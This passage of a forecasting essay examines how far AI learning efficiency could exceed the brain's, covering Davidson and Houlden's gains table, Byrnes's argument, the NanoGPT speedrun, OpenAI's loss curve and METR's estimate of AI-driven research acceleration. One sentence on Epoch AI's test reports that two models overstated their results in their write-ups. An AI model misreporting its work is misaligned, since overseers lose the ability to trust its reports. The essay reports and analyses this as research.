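He also compares how much practice machines and people need. He estimates that a professional Go player plays about 40,000 games in ten years, and that AlphaZero needed about the same number to match a champion. His inputs don't support the second figure. He describes AlphaZero's training as 100,000 updates on 4,000 positions each, which is 400 million, a hundred times the total he uses. Even with his lower total, he thinks the brain learned more from each position it imagined, because AlphaZero examined at least ten times as many before every move. He concludes that there is no evidence of the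 brain learning inefficiently. That is a fair summary of his comparisons, but they show only that machines had not overtaken the brain by then, and give no reason to think that they can't.

### Four to ten orders of magnitude beyond the brain

In Forethought's paper on the speed and size of an intelligence explosion, Davidson and Houlden list seven ways a machine might learn more efficiently than a person.

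| Source of the gain | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Training on more data, because the brain has far more synapses than experiences | 10× | 100,000× |
| Spending all learning time on relevant material | 3× | 10× |
| Better teaching material, including demonstrations of superhuman skill | 3× | 300× |
| Freedom from slow signals, local learning rules and other biological constraints | 3× | 100× |
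| Combining the traits that make some people more able than others | 3× | 10× |
| Fundamental improvements to the learning algorithm | 3× | 30× |
| Copies that share information directly instead of through language | 3× | 10× |

The low guesses multiply to about 7,000 (roughly 4 orders of magnitude) and the high ones to about 9 × 10^13 (roughly 14). The paper originally gave the upper total as 12 and corrected it after a reader rechecked the sum. Davidson and Houlden suspect they counted some gains twice, so they cap the range at 10 orders of magnitude.

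Forethought's note on physical limits adds this range to its estimated gap of five orders of magnitude between the brain and a future GPT-6 trained with 10^29 FLOP, for a total of 9 to 15 orders, with a midpoint of 12. If the gap is two orders, as the recent Claude models might suggest, the total would be 6 to 12 orders, with a midpoint of 9.

The largest entry comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain, which is undertrained by that standard. Davidson and Houlden treat each of the brain's 10^14 synapses as a parameter and each of its 10^9 seconds of experience as a token. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training such a network takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the brain's lifetime compute. Hoffmann's formula gives this network a loss of 2.94. The model that reaches the same loss with the least compute has about 255 million parameters and trains on 8.4 billion tokens. This takes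 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, about 47,000 times less. Tamay Besiroglu's calculation for the paper gave a similar reduction of 4.5 orders of magnitude.

The result is hard to believe. If the formula described brains, people would be about as capable as a language model with 255 million parameters, which is smaller than the full version of GPT-2 and much less capable than an adult. Brains evidently learn far more from each second of experience than a transformer learns from a token, so a formula fitted to transformers is a poor guide to what a brain would gain from more data. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a completely different scaling law, and their low guess is only tenfold.

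The answer also depends on what counts as a piece of data. At 500 tokens of vision per second, the same formula gives a saving of about 330-fold. Cannell counts bits instead and finds no shortage of data. He estimates that the senses deliver about 10^15 bits of compressed information in 30 years, about as many as the synapses can store, and he thinks the match is probably no coincidence. Even if the 47,000-fold figure were right, the model that used less compute would need eight times as much data as a person gets, so it would save compute by using data less efficiently.

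Some of the other gains overlap. Better teaching material and more time on relevant material are hard to separate, since a good curriculum mostly avoids wasting the learner's time. Cutting out history and poetry also produces a narrower machine, which makes the target easier without improving the learning algorithm. Biological constraints, differences between people and fundamental improvements all concern how the brain learns, and one discovery could account for parts of all three. Davidson and Houlden base the entry for differences between people on a rough guess that doubling a brain's compute adds 30 IQ points, so 100 points would take about ten times the compute. Better communication between copies makes a team more productive but doesn't reduce the compute that one machine needs to learn.

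If we drop communication and relevance and count the three improvements to the algorithm as a single gain of 3× to 100×, the range falls to between 90-fold and three-billion-fold. If we also leave out the gain from the brain being undertrained, the range is 9-fold to 30,000-fold. Learning more efficiently than the brain still seems possible, but how much more depends largely on the undertraining estimate, which rests on a formula for transformers.

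Davidson and Houlden estimate how much more capable a machine could become with a fixed amount of training compute, and they express the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. They call the limits on this kind of progress upwards limits. The halving times in the forecasting formula measure downwards progress, in which ability stays fixed and the compute needed to reach it falls. Davidson and Houlden think there may be much less room for downwards progress, because nobody could train a human-level system with the compute that GPT-4 uses to process a single input. A method that gives a developer using 10^24 FLOP the equivalent of five orders of magnitude more compute might therefore let that developer train a system far more capable than a person, without letting anyone train a system as capable as a person with 10^19 FLOP.

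One reader of the paper asked why the guess for fundamental improvements was 3–30× and not 300× or three million, since known physical limits hardly constrain it. Davidson agreed that this entry was "especially ungrounded". He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess at possible gains, and he said the true uncertainty was wider than the model allowed. He later added warnings to the paper. He still thought the exercise had some value, because the people he asked could have failed to think of any large improvements beyond the brain, but they thought of several.

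Another discussion was about whether gains of this size have a precedent. The paper says they would exceed anything in the record, as Epoch AI had found improvements of only about two orders of magnitude, for GPT-2's level of performance over three years. A reader replied that this was a downward measurement and therefore little evidence about upward gains, and Davidson agreed that this weakened his argument. The reader also noted that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson thought this comparison was less useful because chips started out much worse than what evolution had produced.

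### A different learning algorithm

Cannell thinks deep learning rediscovered the brain's methods, and cites studies in which language models and the brain's language areas learned similar internal representations. Byrnes thinks the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings and accounts for most of human intelligence. He has worked out what would follow if this algorithm differed from a deep network as much as, for example, a system that searches for small programs to explain its experience does. He did not argue that it does differ that much. When a reader objected that the whole argument depended on the assumptions, he replied that he had only meant to show what they imply.

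On those assumptions, the scaling laws of deep networks would not apply to the new algorithm, and it would need about as much data as a person does. It could need about 10^24 FLOP at first, and soon far less, as programmers replaced simulated circuits with direct calculations like the sine wave. Byrnes thought it plausible (a chance of more than 25 per cent) that training would cost less than $10 million. He estimated that turning a first crude version into an industrial system would take perhaps three to six years. Deep learning took about seven years to get from AlexNet to GPT-2, but a new method would start with much of deep learning's hardware, tools and investment.

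If Byrnes is right, we can't extend the measured trend to predict when machines will learn as efficiently as people. A halving time of eight months describes how fast developers improve deep networks. Those networks may always need at least, say, 10^25 FLOP, and the brain's algorithm might be discovered next year or remain unknown for decades. Once someone found it, the compute requirement would drop by orders of magnitude at once, without a series of halvings first.

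The evidence on whether the brain and language models learn by different algorithms is mixed. Similar representations don't imply similar learning, because a model could form the same representations of language much less efficiently, after reading thousands of times more text than a person does. Frank found that children get faster at learning words while small language models do not. This is consistent with different algorithms, but also with similar algorithms if children's memory grows as they get older.

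Cannell argues that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and that evolution has had too little time since our early ancestors to invent a major new design. This counts against the idea that only people have the algorithm, but Byrnes's argument would work equally well if all other mammals had it too.

### How quickly a new method reaches its ceiling

Byrnes's interest in the history of language models comes from an older dispute, which he describes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. One side, which he loosely associates with Christiano, thinks that people working on a method very quickly get close to the best efficiency it can reach with the available data and hardware. The other side expects many improvements that take thousands of person-years to discover and together increase efficiency by orders of magnitude.

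Byrnes sides with the first school and thinks the history of language models supports it, though not strongly. He relies partly on his estimate that learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018. The mistake in the Kaplan rule lasted two years, but it mattered only for large runs, and he points out that finding it required many expensive ones. Software speedups also have firm limits. He guesses that a hastily written training program might be 20 times slower than it could be, and might still be about three times slower many months later. After that, engineers run into constraints such as needing at least one bit to store a number.

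Cannell makes a similar point in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He notes that programmers such as John Carmack, known for the video game *Doom*, rather quickly got about as much as possible out of each new generation of hardware.

Image classification is the obvious counterexample. The compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold over seven years, and Byrnes says he did not check whether this fits his view. Language modelling may be another. The cost of training a model to match GPT-2 fell 600-fold in seven years, though Byrnes attributes part of that drop to cheaper hardware and fuller use of chips.

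How much these cases count against Byrnes depends on what counts as a method, since he exempts shifts to a new paradigm from the rule. If GoogLeNet, ShuffleNet and EfficientNet are one method, image classification took at least seven years to approach its ceiling, but if each is a new method, almost no evidence could contradict the first school. The definition also matters for forecasting, because if methods reach their ceilings quickly, the smooth trend is a series of steps, and its slope depends on how often someone invents a new method. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes produced 88 per cent of a decade's gains in language modelling, which fits this pattern rather well.

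Byrnes expects the brain's algorithm to reach its ceiling even faster than language models did. The algorithm would not depend on slowly improving training data, and cheap training runs would let researchers test ideas much more often.

### What a floor would look like in the data

Suppose that a human-level machine takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, that the requirement can never fall below a floor F, and that the part above the floor halves every eight months. After t months the requirement is

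C(t) = F + (10^26 − F) × 2^(−t/8)

The table gives the requirement in units of 10^24 FLOP, the human budget, for three cases.

| Years from now | No floor | Floor at the human budget | Floor at ten times the human budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 35 | 36 | 42 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 21 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 14 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.5 | 10.5 |

After two years, a floor at the human budget changes the requirement by only 7 per cent. A floor ten times higher changes it by 70 per cent, but even that is small compared with the noise, since Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference between a single company's efficient and inefficient models. The effect of a floor becomes large enough to see in the third and fourth years, when the requirement has nearly stopped falling.

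An exponential fit draws a straight line through the logarithm of the requirement and estimates the starting level and the halving time, neither of which describes a floor. A researcher could add a floor, F, to the formula and estimate it too, but two years of data would fit a floor at 10^24, a floor at 10^20 and no floor almost equally well. The curve bends only near the floor, and without that bend the data can't distinguish the three.

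A limit could give more warning if progress slows gradually as efficiency approaches it. Davidson and Houlden's model assumes that each doubling of efficiency reduces the return on further research by the same amount, until the return reaches zero at the limit. Halfway to the limit in orders of magnitude, doubling cumulative research effort yields half as many efficiency doublings as it did at the start. A forecaster who tracked both research effort and efficiency could notice this decline before progress stopped. But Davidson and Houlden say the assumption could be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse long before the limit, perhaps because further gains need very large experiments, or they might hold up until efficiency is within a factor of ten of the limit.

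A flat stretch in the data also would not prove a limit on how efficiently the ability can be learned. Researchers might have lost interest in that target, or one family of methods might have stopped improving before anyone found a better one. If progress on LSTMs had stopped in 2016, a forecaster could easily have mistaken this for a limit on language modelling, a year before the transformer appeared.

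## What could keep the gains coming or slow them

Every wait calculated so far assumes that the compute requirement keeps halving every H months. Past halvings came while AI companies were spending more each year on finding them, by hiring more researchers and giving them more chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that each improvement takes more work than the last, and that growth in staff and compute has roughly made up for this. H therefore depends partly on how fast research effort has grown. If that growth slowed, the halvings would come further apart even if efficiency were nowhere near a limit.

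### Returns to software research

The returns to software research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles each time research input doubles. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the usual estimate, which divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If research input doubles every T months, then

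H = T/r

If research input doubles every 12 months (T) and r is 1.5, the requirement halves every eight months (H). If companies grew more slowly and research input took two years to double, H would be 16 months, and a hundredfold gap would take 8.9 years to close instead of 4.4.

Estimating r is hard because both growth rates are uncertain. An eight-month halving time means efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year. If research input doubled each year over the same period, r was 1.5, but if it tripled, r was about 0.95.

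The difference between those two values matters a lot if AI systems do the research. If a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research, doubling its software's efficiency lets it run twice as much AI labour, so research input also doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long a hundredfold gap would take to close if the first doubling took eight months and efficiency had no upper limit.

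| r | Length of each halving compared with the previous one | Wait to close a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 66 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19× | 7.6 years |
| 1 | the same | 4.4 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87× | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71× | 2.0 years |

Above 1, progress speeds up without any new chips or staff, and below 1 it slows down.

Some algorithmic gains grow with the size of the training run, which can make r look too high. In an invented example from Davidson, a 2026 model takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and 2025 methods would need 10^26 FLOP to match it. The new methods are 3.3 times as efficient at that scale, but only 2.5 times as efficient at the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. Using the second figure would lower r by about a quarter. Davidson guesses that the real correction is small because companies measure their progress every few months.

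### The price of one per cent

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that lets outsiders see how much effort went into improvements, which they can't do in most AI research. Entrants use eight chips of a fixed type to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and compete to get its loss on a sample of web text down to 3.28 in the least time. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Almost all of that 31-fold speedup came from using fewer FLOP, so the contest measures roughly what H measures.

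In 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the 77 records. Ideas that contributors took directly from published research made training 6.7 times faster. Ideas they adapted from elsewhere made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented for the contest another 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The invention in that early record was Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's weights, which developers of much larger models later adopted.

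METR also estimated that, up to about the nineteenth record, each 1 per cent speed-up cost roughly $200 of contributors' time. After that, each took about 16 hours, which METR valued at $150 an hour and rounded to $2,500. Halving the training time takes about 69 successive gains of 1 per cent, which would cost $14,000 in labour at the earlier rate and about $170,000 at the later one.

These figures rest on interviews with two prolific contributors about six of their records, and on a language model's guesses about the rest. The figure for early effort is also too low, because it leaves out the work of the researchers whose ideas the contributors borrowed. METR found that an invented change took about eight times as much effort per 1 per cent gain as a borrowed one. Much of the rise in effort therefore came from running out of ready-made ideas.

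The price then stayed flat as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, whereas steadily diminishing returns would have raised it. METR doubts that it would stay flat over a wider range. A very small model is also a special case, because experiments on it need little compute. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", which is much less likely to be true of a model that takes months to train.

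METR then set AI agents to work on the same contest, starting from the seventy-eighth record and spending up to $10,000 on each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 cut the training time by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 made at least as much progress per dollar as people up to a budget of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so up to $3,300. Beyond those budgets, people made more progress per dollar. The contest's maintainer described most of the agents' changes as "fiddling with knobs". Newer models have replaced both, and METR thinks its set-up wasted money on experiments, so these figures are probably out of date. The pattern of quick small gains followed by a plateau is more informative, because a long series of halvings requires research that doesn't plateau.

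### A sharp bend in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a common measure that rival companies could use when they agree on safety standards. OpenAI tested all the models on the same held-out sample of its own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

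The measurement has weaknesses. OpenAI says the held-out sample is small. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) says the data may also not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If the newer tokenizer produces fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, and the change could have hidden some progress in 2024. The early slope would then be too flat and the bend too sharp. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but doubtful.

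Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. We can't compare the heights of the two curves because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

Loss also doesn't reflect the gains from post-training. By Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90 per cent faster within that period, around April 2024, as reasoning models were arriving.

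In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that the slope of OpenAI's loss changed sevenfold, while two broad capability indices stayed on trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

### Why loss can fall faster while H stays the same

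Pretraining loss depends on effective compute, so OpenAI could have made loss fall faster by enlarging its training runs, even if its methods kept improving at the same rate. The following example is invented and assumes that each doubling of effective compute lowers loss by the same amount.

| Doublings per year | Before the bend | After the bend |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pretraining compute | −1 | 2 |
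| Effective compute | 0.5 | 3.5 |

In this example, the developer at first halves its pretraining compute each year, perhaps to make models that are cheaper to run, and later quadruples it each year. Loss falls seven times as fast after the change, even though H stays at eight months. To work out a halving time from OpenAI's curve, a forecaster would also need to know the compute used for each of the 13 models.

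There is some evidence that OpenAI's compute did change in this way. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem. In this account, OpenAI applied two years of ordinary human research to one model and then quickly enlarged its runs using chips it already had. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, close to the bend, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

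Mowshowitz's reading of the data fits this account. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, a much older and unusually large model. Part of the steep fall therefore only recovered a level that OpenAI had already reached by using more compute.

If gw is right, the bend is weak evidence about future halvings, because a company can get a jump from two years of saved-up ideas or from its spare chips only once. AI assistance with research could produce the same bend, but its effect might continue and even grow as the models improve. We can't tell from the loss curve alone which explanation is right.

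### How much AI is speeding up research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used confidential company information. Its central estimate, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR measured progress on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

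Outsiders can't check the second claim. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, worked out what a doubling would imply. In an ordinary year, let a be the amount that better methods contribute to the growth of effective compute, and c the amount that larger training runs contribute. If the total doubles while c stays the same, methods must contribute 2a + c. When c is between half of a and all of it, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. An eight-month halving time would then shrink to about three months, and a hundredfold gap would close in less than two years.

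Researchers' labour has to rise by more than that, because experiments also need compute. Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter about equally, so labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up, this gives four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. Cotra warns that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

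**Other causes of the speed-up at Anthropic.** Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute for experiments^0.45

In this model, tripling the pace takes about seven times as much labour if compute for experiments grows no faster than before, but only three times as much if the company also triples that compute. Tadepalli argues that a company would have good reason to give its researchers more chips once they had become more productive. Accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 per cent to less than half. AI would still have prompted the extra spending, but a company can't keep tripling its chips at will.

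The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so Anthropic might have gotten the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year later. Nobody credits AI assistance for the 2024 change, because the agents of that time weren't good enough. On this view, Anthropic's faster pace is a one-time increase, and nothing suggests that it will keep accelerating.

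Google DeepMind's experience also suggests a smaller effect. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. DeepMind and Anthropic could both be right, since they use different models and measure progress on different internal scales.

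Epoch AI tested research ability directly in the same month. It asked two models to invent a training method that matched one people had recently found, which the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they could invent one.

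Epoch AI's result and METR's finding at Anthropic are compatible if AI mostly speeds up research tasks such as writing code and running experiments, rather than coming up with new ideas. That would help a lot when there are many small improvements to find. It would do less to bring forward a rare large change like the transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two large changes produced most of a decade's gains in language modelling.

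### Whether compute holds research back

The feedback loop from better software to more AI labour needs a higher r to accelerate if experiments also require chips. With compute for experiments held fixed, doubling AI labour in Tadepalli's formula speeds up research by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. This means r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to speed up on its own. At the r of 1.5 in the earlier example, progress would gradually slow.

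In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) discusses evidence that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled while training compute grew no faster than before. This counts against the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck, that extra research labour barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. It does not test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. It also doesn't show what would happen to algorithmic progress if training runs stopped growing.

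Tadepalli's argument weakens even the first of these conclusions. Davidson points to steady growth in training compute, but researchers use a separate pool of chips for experiments. If Anthropic enlarged that pool quickly, its faster progress is no evidence that labour can substitute for compute.

METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating after AI takes over the research, is more likely than before but "far from inevitable".

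A shortage of compute might slow progress towards the human budget less than it slows progress at the frontier. A company with enough compute for a training run of 10^27 FLOP could instead run a thousand full-size experiments at 10^24 FLOP. Researchers could therefore test new methods at the scale of a human lifetime, without guessing how results from tiny models will carry over. But as long as models trained at that scale fall well short of a person, researchers would still depend on the proxies that worried Cotra, such as loss and benchmark scores.
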